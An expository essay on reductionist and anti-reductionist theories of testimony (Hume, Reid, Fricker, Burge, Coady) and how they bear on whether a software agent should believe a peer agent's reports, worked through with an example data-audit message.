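# Theories of testimony and whether an agent should accept a peer's claims by default, part by part, or only on independent grounds

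## The question: what to believe of another agent's report

Testimony, in philosophy, is a report that a speaker offers as true and that a hearer may believe because the speaker gave it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts every occasion on which one person tells another something, including a stranger's directions to the station or a colleague's remark that the printer is broken. Most of what anyone knows about history, geography or other people's lives comes from testimony. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato and Locke both ranked testimony below other sources of belief because the hearer does not check the report and depends on the sincerity and reliability of other people, often strangers.

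Philosophers still disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a report. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs independent grounds for thinking the report reliable, which are reasons that don't rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists, also called non-reductionists, hold that the hearer may believe the report unless there is some reason against it. The dispute goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century.

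The dispute has recently come to matter for software agents too. A software agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and can send messages to other such programs. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) describes teams in which one agent generates data for days while others review and audit it. No member of such a team sees everything, so each has to rely on the others. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B, answered mathematics problems after seeing the answers of two other agents. It got 73.0% right in the standard setting, but only 5.4% when both of the other agents were wrong. In a second configuration, the same model fell from 86.5% to 48.7%. Current models are much stronger, so these figures may not carry over to them, but an agent that takes its peers' word clearly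 risks repeating their mistakes.

### Belief, justification and defeat

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "belief" as an engineering abstraction for an evidence-based commitment that a system stores, updates and allows to influence what it does later. They do not claim that language models have humanlike beliefs, and their definition is sufficient here. In this sense, an agent believes a peer's claim if it writes the claim into its memory as a fact and later reasons from it.

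A belief is justified, roughly, when it rests on evidence, reasons or a method that tends to indicate the truth. Justified beliefs can still be false, since even a careful auditor may draw an unlucky sample. Someone who answers a question by tossing a coin may be right without being justified.

A belief can also lose its justification. A reason that removes the justification is called a defeater. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who takes a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" and then finds that their coffee tastes of salt. Their belief that the bowl held sugar was reasonable until they tasted the coffee.

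The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives examples of the two kinds of defeater that matter most here. In the first, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that one is there, but the owner tells her that the field has no sheep. This is a rebutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to think her belief false. In the second, a visitor to a factory sees red widgets on the assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are. This is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the evidence's support for the belief without giving a reason to think the belief false. Both defeaters come from testimony, and an agent will likewise often have to rely on one peer to learn of reasons to doubt another's report.

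### An audit message and its two receivers

Suppose a company plans to release a product that uses customer data, and an audit agent inspects the data first. The agent sends its findings as a structured message, divided into labelled parts called fields. The example below uses five of the seven field labels from *Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence* (Xu, 2026), leaving out motivation and mood.

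| Field | What goes in it | The audit agent's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| focus | what the message is centrally about | customer dataset v3 |
| issue | risks, gaps, assumptions, open questions | two per cent of records lack consent |
| commitment | who will do what, by when | the data team will delete them by Friday |
| perspective | whose viewpoint, in what situation | audit agent, sample of 500 records |
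| intent | the desired change or purpose | release on Monday |

Two agents receive the audit agent's report. One handles legal compliance and has to stop the company from using personal data without permission. The other maintains the team's knowledge base, which the rest of the team consults for facts. The audit agent is a peer of both and has no authority over them, so neither is required to believe what it reports.

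Philosophers of testimony usually work with a simpler case, in which one speaker tells one hearer one thing. The audit message contains several kinds of claim. The issue field describes the data, based on a sample in which two per cent is ten records. In the commitment field, the audit agent passes on somebody else's promise, which it cannot itself keep or break. Whether that counts as testimony depends on the definition. C. A. J. Coady's 1992 definition requires the speaker to have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly, and an auditor may have none of these on what the data team will do that week. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, puts no restriction on the subject or the speaker's relation to it. Her broad definition suits the example better, since a receiver could come to believe any of the five fields on the audit agent's word.

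### Three policies

**Accept by default.** The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the anti-reductionist thesis Presumptive Right. It holds that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no standing reason to think the report false or unlikely to be true. Under this policy, both receivers store all five fields when the message arrives. A defeater would change that. If the compliance agent already holds a scan showing consent for every record, the scan rebuts the issue field. Learning that the audit agent opened version 2 by mistake would undercut the field, because version 3 may or may not have the same fault. Some anti-reductionists add that the hearer must watch for defeaters.

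**Accept only on independent grounds.** The reductionist thesis, Positive Reasons in the same entry, keeps the condition about defeaters and adds another: the hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The quarrel is entirely over this addition. Say the compliance agent has recounted the records itself after earlier audits, and the audit agent's figures held up. It may then believe the new message. The knowledge-base agent started work this morning and has no such history, so it may not, although it received exactly the same words. A note from a third agent praising the auditor would not help it, since the note is more testimony. (Reductionists differ on how strict to be here. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, asks only that the case for a speaker should not lean on that speaker's own testimony, which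 might let the note in if the newcomer had reason to trust whoever wrote it.)

**Accepting a report field by field, according to the receiver's role,** is the rule in Xu's software. Each receiver has role weights, which set how much each field counts for an agent with its job. In Xu's sample settings, a legal agent gives commitment a weight of 2.0 and a knowledge agent gives it 0.5, while both give focus 2.0. So the compliance agent would attend closely to the promised deletion, while the knowledge-base agent would keep the dataset and its defect and give little weight to the promise. The weights describe only the receiver's job, so they don't account for the auditor's record.

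### Relevance, truth and action

These policies do not all answer the same question, so it would be a mistake to treat them as rivals on a scale from trusting to suspicious, with the field-by-field rule somewhere in the middle.

A receiver can ask whether a given field is relevant to its job, and role weights are one way to answer. Xu words the test for an incoming message as "Is this signal relevant to me?" Philosophers mostly skip this question because the hearer in their examples already wants the information, such as the location of a hotel.

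The receiver can also ask whether the field is true. Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about when a hearer is justified in taking a report to be true. Credibility is how likely a claim is to be true, and a claim can be high in either credibility or relevance and low in the other. The audit agent may have copied "release on Monday" correctly from the company calendar, which makes it highly credible but, a month later, useless to the knowledge base. The deletion by Friday matters enormously to the compliance agent, but that doesn't make the data team more likely to finish it on time. Xu lists as a limit of the Mesh Memory Protocol that it does not itself detect or prevent hallucinated content, meaning statements that a model has made up. The protocol does keep a trail from each claim back to its source, so that somebody can audit the claim afterwards.

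An agent must also decide what to do about a report, and it can sensibly act on one it does not believe. The compliance agent might think the two per cent figure is probably wrong and still hold up Monday's release, because using data without consent could break the law and a day's delay may do very little harm. It can also believe a report and only file it.

An agent also has to choose how to file a peer's report in a knowledge base. Fricker describes the whole problem of testimony as the step from "the speaker asserted that P" to "P", and an agent can file the report without taking that step. It can store "the audit agent reported that two per cent of records lack consent" instead of "two per cent of records lack consent". The first entry commits it only to what it received, while the second will look like a fact about the data to every agent that consults it later.

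### Grounds for a speaker and checks on a claim

Fricker distinguishes between the evidence a hearer has about a claim from other sources and the evidence the hearer gets from the fact that a particular speaker made it. Reductionists do not want hearers to verify everything, and most of the confusion about this comes from failing to separate these two kinds of evidence.

Grounds for trusting a speaker are specific to that speaker. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend says he has a new puppy. When he made similar announcements in the past, the hearer went to his house and saw the animal. Those visits give the hearer a reason, from their own observation and memory, to think the friend reliable about pets, so they can believe him this time without going to check.

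A check tests the claim itself. The compliance agent could open customer dataset v3 and count the missing consents. If it finds two per cent missing, it knows the figure from counting, and the audit agent's message adds nothing. Fricker insists that a hearer who accepts that a speaker told the truth only because she already knows the fact has not learned it through testimony. Instead, her knowledge of the fact is evidence that the speaker is credible. That evidence is still useful, because enough checks of past reports make a track record, which is one ground for believing the next report unchecked.

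Judging the speaker's trustworthiness separately from the other evidence also helps when the two conflict. The audit agent, accurate until now, might report that ninety per cent of records lack consent, while the compliance agent's own intake log shows a consent form for nearly every customer. Fricker advises the hearer to take the speaker's trustworthiness as they would have judged it before the startling report, and to weigh that against the other evidence. If the compliance agent instead trusted the auditor less because its claim seemed implausible, it would count the intake log twice, once against the claim and once against the auditor.

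"Independent" means different things for grounds and for checks. Grounds are independent when they do not rest on testimony, while a check is independent when its method's errors do not depend on the peer's errors. Rerunning the audit agent's own script over the same 500 records is hardly a check, because it would repeat any bug in the script and any oddity in the sample. A second agent's agreement may be worth as little, since, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) points out, agents that agree may be relying on the same evidence.

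Both sides of the dispute allow trust and checking, so "trust or verify" misstates it. A reductionist who has good grounds to trust a speaker can accept a claim without verifying it. Fricker calls it absurd to demand extensive vetting of every speaker before accepting a word he says; she asks the hearer to keep assessing him during the exchange, from whatever cues are available, and to respond if something looks wrong. Anti-reductionists can check as many claims as they like, and must stop trusting once they have a defeater. The two sides disagree about a message from an unknown peer when the receiver has no evidence against it and no chance to check. The knowledge-base agent is in that position on its first morning. It may enter the two per cent figure as a fact if default trust is right, but may enter only that the audit agent reported the figure if reductionism is right.

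## Reductionism: accept a report only on independent grounds

Reductionism takes its name from a claim about where the justification for believing testimony comes from. On this view, a hearer who justifiably believes a report does so through perception, memory and inference, which also justify the hearer's other beliefs about the world. The Positive Reasons thesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a hearer justified in believing a speaker if and only if the hearer has:

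- (a) positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, which do not ultimately rest on testimony; and
- (b) no undefeated defeater.

The word "ultimately" makes clause (a) demanding. A patient who trusts a doctor because of the diploma on the wall is relying on a university's testimony about the doctor's training. If the patient trusts the university because it is famous, that trust also rests on testimony. A strict reductionist follows the chain back until it ends in something the patient saw, remembers or worked out.

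### Hume's argument from experience

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume starts from his general view that people learn which things go together only by finding them together. He thinks reason alone can't discover a connection between any two things, and he sees no reason to exempt a report and the fact it describes. People believe witnesses and historians, he writes, "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between" testimony and reality. Experience has also taught them that witnesses tend to be right because memory is fairly retentive, most people incline towards the truth, and people feel shame when caught in a falsehood.

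If trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume thinks a hearer should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or hesitate or protest too violently. He weighs the evidence by subtracting the smaller number of experiences from the larger. A hundred experiences on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance.

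The content of a report matters too, because it may conflict with the hearer's experience. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thinks the prince reasoned justly, since nothing he had seen resembled water turning hard. But the accounts were true, so the example also shows a drawback of reductionism, since a careful hearer can miss a truth that a credulous one would accept.

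### The global and the local inference

Later reductionists disagree about which experience matters. Global reductionists appeal to the reliability of testimony in general. Applied to the audit message, their inference runs:

1. The audit agent reported that two per cent of the records lack consent.
2. Reports are generally true.
3. So, probably, two per cent of the records lack consent.

Local reductionists replace the second premise:

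1. The audit agent reported that two per cent of the records lack consent.
2. The audit agent is trustworthy about missing consents on this occasion.
3. So, probably, two per cent of the records lack consent.

A receiver learns the first premise by reading the message, so only the second is hard to establish. The global premise, once established, would cover every speaker, including strangers, while the local premise needs new support for each speaker and subject.

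Fricker, who defends the local version, divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. The speaker must be sincere in making this particular statement. The speaker must also be competent on the matter, which means that if the speaker were sincerely to assert that P, then P would be the case. Fricker uses "were" and "would" because she wants competence to depend on what the speaker is like. Logicians also use a weaker conditional that is true whenever its second half is true, and a fool who happened to name the winner of a horse race would satisfy it.

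A track record can establish that property, but Fricker thinks understanding the speaker is a better way, because it explains why the record has been good and when it might stop being good. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer fed every day until the day he killed it, and says it would have been less surprised if it had understood the farmer. Similarly, a compliance agent that knows how the audit script finds missing consent forms is better placed to judge its next count than one that knows only that the last six were right.

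### Gullibility

Fricker demands independent grounds mainly because she thinks trusting without them is gullible. She calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In a later exchange, quoted in Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010), she explains that a gullible person's policy for responding to testimony fails to screen out false reports.

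Her argument starts from the commonsense observation that people lie, make honest mistakes, and on some subjects say false things quite often. She adds a general rule that if a significant percentage of Fs are not G, nobody should conclude that something is G merely because it is an F. If F is "report" and G is "true", it follows that nobody should believe a report merely because somebody made it. The strength of the argument depends on what percentage counts as significant. If one report in a thousand were false, believing reports on that basis would look sensible, so the argument is strongest on subjects where false reports are common.

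In *Critical notice*, a review of Coady's book on testimony, Fricker (1995) describes the presumptive right as an exemption from monitoring and assessing the speaker. She requires hearers to make this assessment, but says it is mostly unconscious, and afterwards a hearer may only be able to say that the speaker seemed perfectly normal. While monitoring, the hearer may assume by default that the speaker is sincere and, on everyday matters such as the speaker's name, workplace or breakfast, also competent. On subjects where people often err, the hearer needs specific knowledge of this speaker's abilities and circumstances.

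These defaults bring Fricker close to her opponents. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, counts any default of trustworthiness, however qualified, as anti-reductionism, though he adds that the label is unimportant. Fricker answers that her hearer stays alert and would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. Her position therefore depends a good deal on whether people can detect such signs.

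### Circular or scarce evidence

Coady objects that nobody could establish global reductionism's second premise. A hearer who checks Alice's word by asking Bill must then check Bill's, and eventually either returns to Alice or needs another witness. If the hearer sets aside everyone else's word, little evidence is left. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world for themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also notes that Hume uses other people's observations as evidence that testimony is reliable.

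James Van Cleve replies that he has personally confirmed many reports. He has seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and thousands of times he has found the beer in the fridge or the restroom down the hall where somebody said it would be. In his view, the share of his checks that succeeded is what matters, however few of his beliefs he has checked. Pollsters similarly generalize from a thousand voters to a whole country. But pollsters try to draw a representative sample, while Van Cleve's leans heavily towards things that are easy to check. Finding the beer is therefore weak evidence that people are right about things that are harder to check, such as the circulation of the blood.

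Shogenji's reply is more ambitious, because it lets the hearer use testimony in the test without first assuming that testimony is credible. Suppose one person reports snow in Maine, another says that southbound trains usually come from there, and the hearer then sees a southbound train with snow on its roof. The snow seems to confirm the first report only if the hearer already believes the second, which would make the test circular. Shogenji answers that the hearer needs to assume only that the two people said these things, and can then test the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible. Snow on the roof is much more likely if that hypothesis is true, so seeing it supports the hypothesis.

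In symbols, let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T the fact that people made these reports, and N the observation of snow on the train. The probability calculus guarantees that

if P(N | C and T) > P(N | T), then P(C | N and T) > P(C | T).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hearer initially gives C a probability of 0.5, and expects a snowy roof with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false. Seeing the snow raises the probability of C to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Most observations would change it much less, but there are many of them. Whenever an expectation that rests partly on somebody's word comes true, credibility gains a little support, even if the hearer wasn't trying to test it.

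This answers the charge of circularity, but it is a weaker answer to the scarcity of evidence. Snow on a train supports what people say about weather and railways more than what they say about medieval history, where few of a hearer's expectations are ever tested.

Fricker gives up the global project. Every child acquires language and a picture of the world by trusting people, so she considers it hopeless to rebuild that picture without testimony. She also considers it unnecessary, since a hearer needs grounds only for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Those grounds can include other people's testimony but not the speaker's own, so her requirement is looser than clause (a). On the strict reading, Coady's difficulty returns at the local level, because most people's ideas about who is likely to know what came largely from other people.

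### Testimony is too mixed to have one reliability

Fricker has another objection to the global premise, which would hold even if someone had time to check everything. Testimony in the broad sense includes whatever people seriously assert to inform one another, and she calls it a "rag-bag category". People are usually right about their own taste in music but much less reliable about politics, so their average reliability across the two is a poor guide to either.

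Trustworthiness therefore depends on the topic as well as the speaker. Someone who often gets things wrong can still be right about having a headache, and a generally reliable person may be a bad source on a matter that involves her emotions, a notoriously tricky question, or something she was badly placed to observe. Hume allows for some of this, since he makes the strength of testimony depend on how constantly a particular kind of report has accompanied a particular kind of object, so his view is less global than the label now attached to him suggests.

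A global reductionist could instead rely on generalisations about kinds of report, such as weather reports or medical advice. The hearer would then have to establish each generalisation separately, which would make the shortage of first-hand evidence worse.

### Children and strangers

Young children seem to learn from their parents without any grounds. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father tells his five-year-old son that Australia is a large country with a continent to itself. The boy believes this without reasoning from his father's track record, and he could not have reasoned from a track record when he formed his first beliefs from testimony. If his belief about Australia is still justified, clause (a) is false.

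Van Cleve accepts the consequence and holds that such beliefs are justified only pragmatically. In her 1994 essay, Fricker suggests that people who find her theory too demanding for children may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her 1995 review as the source of a mixed view, which requires positive reasons from adults but not from children who are still developing.

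Shogenji thinks that even young children have the evidence reductionism requires. Before a child can receive testimony, she must learn what words mean, which she does by matching sounds with what she perceives. If people say "amer" when they taste something that she also finds bitter, the match jointly supports the hypotheses that "amer" means bitter and that these people tell the truth. By the time she understands what people say, she already has evidence that they are credible. She couldn't spell out this inference, but Shogenji claims only that her perceptions and memories would justify her trust. But this evidence too comes from particular subjects. Learning words for tastes and animals supports trusting her father about tastes and animals, but gives less support for trusting him about Australia.

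The infant/child objection may not favour either side. Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, argues that if it undermines reductionism, a variant of it undermines non-reductionism as well. Graham, in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, considers her argument alongside the evidence that children trust selectively, and concludes that neither vindicates reductionism. *Entitled to trust philosophical frameworks and evidence from children* describes children as tending to trust from an early age, but also as sensitive to inaccurate messages and to characteristics of the speaker. A reductionist needs more than this sensitivity, because a child could notice a bad speaker and still have no positive reason to trust a good one.

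Adults face a similar problem when they ask a stranger for directions in an unfamiliar city. A traveller who is told that the hotel is three blocks down the road seems justified in believing it, yet knows almost nothing about the stranger. A global reductionist can point to other strangers who have given the traveller good directions. A local reductionist can't give that answer as readily, because local reductionism requires grounds that bear on this particular speaker.

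Tim Kenyon replies, in *The Informational Richness of Testimonial Contexts*, that the traveller knows far more than the story suggests. Philosophers tell such stories with very little detail, and their readers then assume that the hearer has very little information. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise observes that someone asking the way will quickly recognise whether the other person is from the area. This is a good reply for a meeting in the street, but it works less well for the knowledge-base agent. On its first morning, the agent has five short fields of text from a sender it has never dealt with, so its situation is much closer to the bare case in the philosophers' stories.

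### How well people detect lies

Fricker says that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner, because there are few expert deceivers. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo studied a closely related ability, telling lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. Their meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

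Michaelian uses this research to argue that Fricker's monitoring protects a hearer hardly better than blind trust. Joseph Shieber has pressed a similar objection. What matters, Michaelian points out, is how often a speaker is honest when the hearer judges her honest, since those are the judgements on which a hearer goes on to believe something. He takes average figures from earlier experiments, in which people judged 77.9% of honest statements honest and, by mistake, 65.1% of dishonest ones too. If b is the share of statements that are honest, the chance that a statement judged honest really is honest is

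0.779b / (0.779b + 0.651(1 − b)).

A hearer who trusts everyone is right in a share b of cases. The formula gives the following comparison.

| Honest statements overall | Honest among those a blind truster accepts | Honest among those a monitoring hearer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.5% |

Monitoring helps a little in every row, but the honesty of the surrounding speakers matters far more. The drawback of monitoring is that the hearer rejects 22% of honest statements.

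People detect lies poorly partly because they look for the wrong signs. Michaelian cites research that found no apparent link between lying and fidgeting or looking away, though many people take these as signs of it. Liars tend to speak in a higher voice and include fewer details, but the differences are small and vary from person to person. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 set of four meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. A hearer who does this is confusing sincerity with competence, which Fricker wants hearers to assess separately.

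The experiments cover only part of what a reductionist relies on. They test judgements of honesty, and Michaelian grants for the sake of argument that hearers use what they know of a speaker to judge her competence. They also mostly give the judge only the speaker's words and manner. Michaelian reports a study by Park and colleagues (2002) of how people had discovered lies outside the laboratory. Information from third parties played a part in about 52% of cases and physical evidence in about 31%, while the speaker's behaviour alone was enough in only about 2%. Fewer than 15% of the discoveries came at the time of the lie. The study had serious limitations, as Park and colleagues acknowledged, but it suggests that hearers do better by keeping track of who told them what than by watching how speakers behave. Michaelian adds that people often forget where a belief came from, so learning that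 a source lied may not lead them to drop what they got from it. An agent can avoid this by storing the sender with each claim.

In a 2013 reply to Michaelian, Dan Sperber argued that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant. If he is right, the table leaves out the main benefit of vigilance, because each row holds the share of honest statements fixed. In a community where nobody checked anything, speakers would have less reason to stay honest, so the last row might not stay accurate for long. His argument supports vigilance as a general practice, but it gives limited help to someone who must justify believing a particular report, because it doesn't show that a hearer can spot a given lie.

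### What the two receivers may believe

Local reductionism treats the compliance agent and the knowledge-base agent differently, and may also treat parts of one message differently. The recounts after earlier audits are good evidence that the auditor can count missing consents, so the compliance agent may believe that ten of the 500 sampled records lack them. But if it recounted only the auditor's samples, it has learned nothing about how well they represent a dataset, and the recounts give it no grounds to believe the figure of two per cent for the whole dataset. Even with a random sample, ten in 500 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about one to three and a half per cent.

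The recounts don't support the commitment field, because skill at counting records is no evidence that the data team keeps its deadlines. The field also contains two claims, and the compliance agent could have good grounds for the first and none for the second. The first is that the data team promised to delete the records. To accept it, the agent needs reason to think that the auditor reports promises accurately. The second is that the records will be gone by Friday, and the evidence for that includes whether the data team has met past deadlines.

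The focus and perspective fields describe which dataset the auditor has just opened and how many records it read. If the speaker were human, these might well be among the everyday matters on which Fricker lets a hearer presume competence by default. But she holds that this default is justified only where people are in fact nearly always right. Before extending it to software, a receiver would need to know how often programs misreport their own actions.

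On the strict reading of clause (a), the knowledge-base agent has almost no independent grounds for accepting the report. If it runs on a language model, most of what it knows about audits came from human-written text, which is largely testimony. Fricker's looser condition would let it use this background, provided that it did not come from the audit agent. But general knowledge of audits does not establish whether this audit agent is reliable, so the knowledge-base agent should still store the two per cent figure as something the audit agent reported.

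These divisions depend on each speaker's record on each topic, so they may not match the receiver's role weights. The compliance agent gives the promised deletion heavy weight, but it has less reason to believe that promise than any other part of the message.

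## Anti-reductionism and the mixed views: accept a report unless there is reason against it

Anti-reductionists would allow the knowledge-base agent to believe the audit message on its first morning. Under their Presumptive Right thesis, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater.

The word "undefeated" is there because a defeater can itself be defeated. If the compliance agent knows that the auditor mistakenly opened version 2 of the dataset instead of version 3, it has a reason to doubt the auditor's report. That reason no longer holds once the agent learns that the two versions contain the same records.

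It is less clear what it takes to "have" a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds. A doxastic defeater is something the hearer already believes. A normative defeater is something the hearer would believe if it had inquired as it should, so an agent that never opened the scan on its own disk may have one. A factual defeater counts against accepting a report simply by being true. Someone who happens to ask the only reliable person in a town full of unreliable ones may have a factual defeater without suspecting it.

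Justification also comes in degrees. Peter Graham, an anti-reductionist, thinks that understanding a report always gives the hearer some justification for believing it, but that this may not be enough to justify the belief overall. On his view, the knowledge-base agent has some reason to believe the two per cent figure, though perhaps not enough to record it as a fact.

### Reid: natural honesty and natural trust

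Thomas Reid made the classic case for default trust in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), part of which appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He begins with a puzzle about language. Listeners expect people to go on using the same words for the same thoughts, although people could do otherwise. Past experience can't guarantee that they will. A promise would be no help either, because the listener would have to trust the words of the promise. Reid concludes that the expectation is part of human nature, and he argues in a similar way about trust:

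1. If people learned from experience to trust testimony, they would trust it least in childhood and more as they grew up.
2. In fact children trust most, and experience teaches them to trust less.
3. So people trust testimony by nature.
4. People also tell the truth by nature, so natural trust usually leads to true beliefs.
5. People believe their senses by nature too, and they are justified in this without first proving that their senses are reliable.
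6. So people are justified in believing testimony, unless they have a reason not to.

Reid states the first four steps almost in these terms. The last two spell out a parallel between testimony and the senses that he calls remarkable and that later anti-reductionists have relied on heavily.

In support of natural honesty, he says that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He compares lying to taking medicine, which people do only for some further purpose. To the objection that people are honest for moral or prudential reasons, he replies that children "keep to truth invariably" before they can understand such reasons. That is doubtful, but he needs only the weaker claim that telling the truth comes more easily than lying. A more serious problem is that natural honesty only makes people say what they believe, and their beliefs may be false.

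Most critics attack the parallel between testimony and the senses. Paul Faulkner objects that speakers can lie, while the things we see and touch cannot. Graham's reply, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a dilemma. If free will makes speakers unpredictable, nobody can gather evidence that a speaker is honest, and reductionism fails too. If speakers are predictable despite their free will, testimony can be as regular as anything we see. Christopher Green adds that deceivers can also mislead our senses by planting fakes. These replies show that the difference is one of degree, but it may still matter, because planted objects are rare and speakers quite often have something to gain from a listener's false belief.

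Reid says that adults, unlike children, learn through reason to suspect some testimony and reject some. Reason can also strengthen testimony. When there are many disinterested witnesses who could not have colluded, he thinks these facts support a report far more than the natural authority of the witnesses' word does. Hume would have agreed with most of that. They disagree about a report when the hearer has no such reasons for or against it, because Reid thinks that human judgement naturally inclines towards belief when nothing counts against it. Without that inclination, he says, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what others tell them.

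His argument rests on facts about human beings, so it would need fresh support before anyone applied it to software.

### Burge: an intelligible message comes from a rational source

Tyler Burge looked for a basis that did not depend on human nature. In "Content Preservation" (1993) he defends the Acceptance Principle, which holds that a person is entitled to accept a message that is intelligible to them and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. For Burge, an entitlement is a right to hold a belief, and the believer need not understand that right or even be aware of it. A small child can therefore be entitled to believe her father without being able to defend that belief.

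Burge also thinks that he can support the principle a priori, which means by reasoning alone, without collecting evidence about how honest people are. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the reasoning in detail. In outline it goes:

1. An intelligible message presented as true is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible message presented as true is a sign of truth.
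4. So a hearer is entitled to accept such a message, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

All these signs can mislead. The first premise rests on the idea that only something that has beliefs and intentions, and acts and thinks for reasons, could produce a meaningful assertion. The second rests on the claims that rational beings rely on perception, memory and inference, which are generally accurate in normal conditions, and that they don't make assertions about matters they know nothing about.

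Lying is sometimes perfectly rational, which is a problem for the second premise. Burge recognizes this and replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, regardless of anyone's interests. A person who lies for good practical reasons sets one function of reason against another and so is not fully rational. The hearer may presume that the speaker isn't doing this unless there is some sign of it.

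Graham grants that one function of reason is to present the truth to the person who is reasoning. A wife who talks herself out of believing strong evidence of her husband's affair is irrational in one way, even if she is happier for it. But he doesn't think it follows that reason also has the function of presenting the truth to other people. Assertion is an action, and people choose actions for practical reasons. Someone who takes a nap instead of a walk because she is tired shows no failure of reason, and a person who lies because it is the best option may show none either. Graham's objection seems right, and without this second function Burge cannot infer a priori that a rational speaker is honest.

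Graham has two further doubts. The first is that even if reason did have this function, it might not usually fulfil it. Almost all sperm fail to fertilise an egg, though that is their function. Rabbits may bolt from imaginary dangers more often than from real ones and still survive. The second doubt is about perception, since much testimony reports what somebody saw. Burge once held that perception must be reliable in normal conditions, but he had given this up by 2003. If nobody can know a priori that speakers' perception is reliable, nobody can know a priori that their reports of what they saw are reliable.

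Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and rejects only Burge's proof of it, so he is not a reductionist. But if the proof fails, the principle needs support from facts about how sincere and competent speakers are, much as Reid's argument does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that Burge's reasoning would work just as well in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and it is hard to believe that everyone there would be entitled to trust them. So somebody has to find out how reliable the speakers are, although on an anti-reductionist view it need not be the hearer.

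### Coady: nobody could understand reports that were mostly false

Coady's argument also starts from what it takes to understand a speaker. He borrows from Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation, the task of understanding a completely unknown language. He imagines explorers meeting a group of Martians.

1. The explorers can learn the Martians' language only by matching their utterances to what is going on around them.
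2. The matching works only if the utterances are mostly true of what is going on.
3. So if the explorers can understand the Martians' reports, those reports are mostly true.
4. People do understand one another's reports.
5. So people's reports are mostly true.

The second premise is plausible for simple cases. If Martians used their word for rain as often in sunshine as in a downpour, nobody could learn that it meant rain.

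The argument fails when it is extended from these cases to reports in general. Graham imagines people who are honest and understand each other, but whose perception or memory is so poor that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. Outsiders could learn the language from what these people say about things in front of them, and would then understand many false reports about everything else. Similarly, a receiver can know what "two per cent of records lack consent" means even if the auditor has never counted correctly.

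Coady's conclusion that people's reports are mostly true is also an odd one for an anti-reductionist to want. It is very nearly the premise that global reductionists need, and that he thinks nobody could establish by checking. A reductionist could accept it from him. Shogenji does something like this when he treats a hearer's success in understanding people as evidence that they are credible. Coady remains an anti-reductionist because he does not require hearers to have this argument, or any other, before they believe what people tell them. His conclusion also concerns testimony as a whole, so Fricker's complaint about averages applies to it too, and it is little evidence about audits in particular.

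### The blogger and the aliens' notebook

Two well-known cases challenge the thesis itself. In Fricker's, someone reads an anonymous blogger's claim on an arbitrary website. In Lackey's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone on the way home from work sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, apparently in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Neither reader has a defeater, so the presumptive right would justify both in believing what they read. Critics find this absurd and conclude that hearers need positive reasons to accept a report.

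The blogger is the weaker case against anti-reductionism. Most people who read blogs know that anyone can publish one and that many bloggers are careless. If that knowledge counts against the claim, the reader has a defeater, and an anti-reductionist can reject the claim too. To avoid this, the critic must imagine a reader who knows nothing about blogs, but it is much less obvious that such a reader would be foolish to believe the claim.

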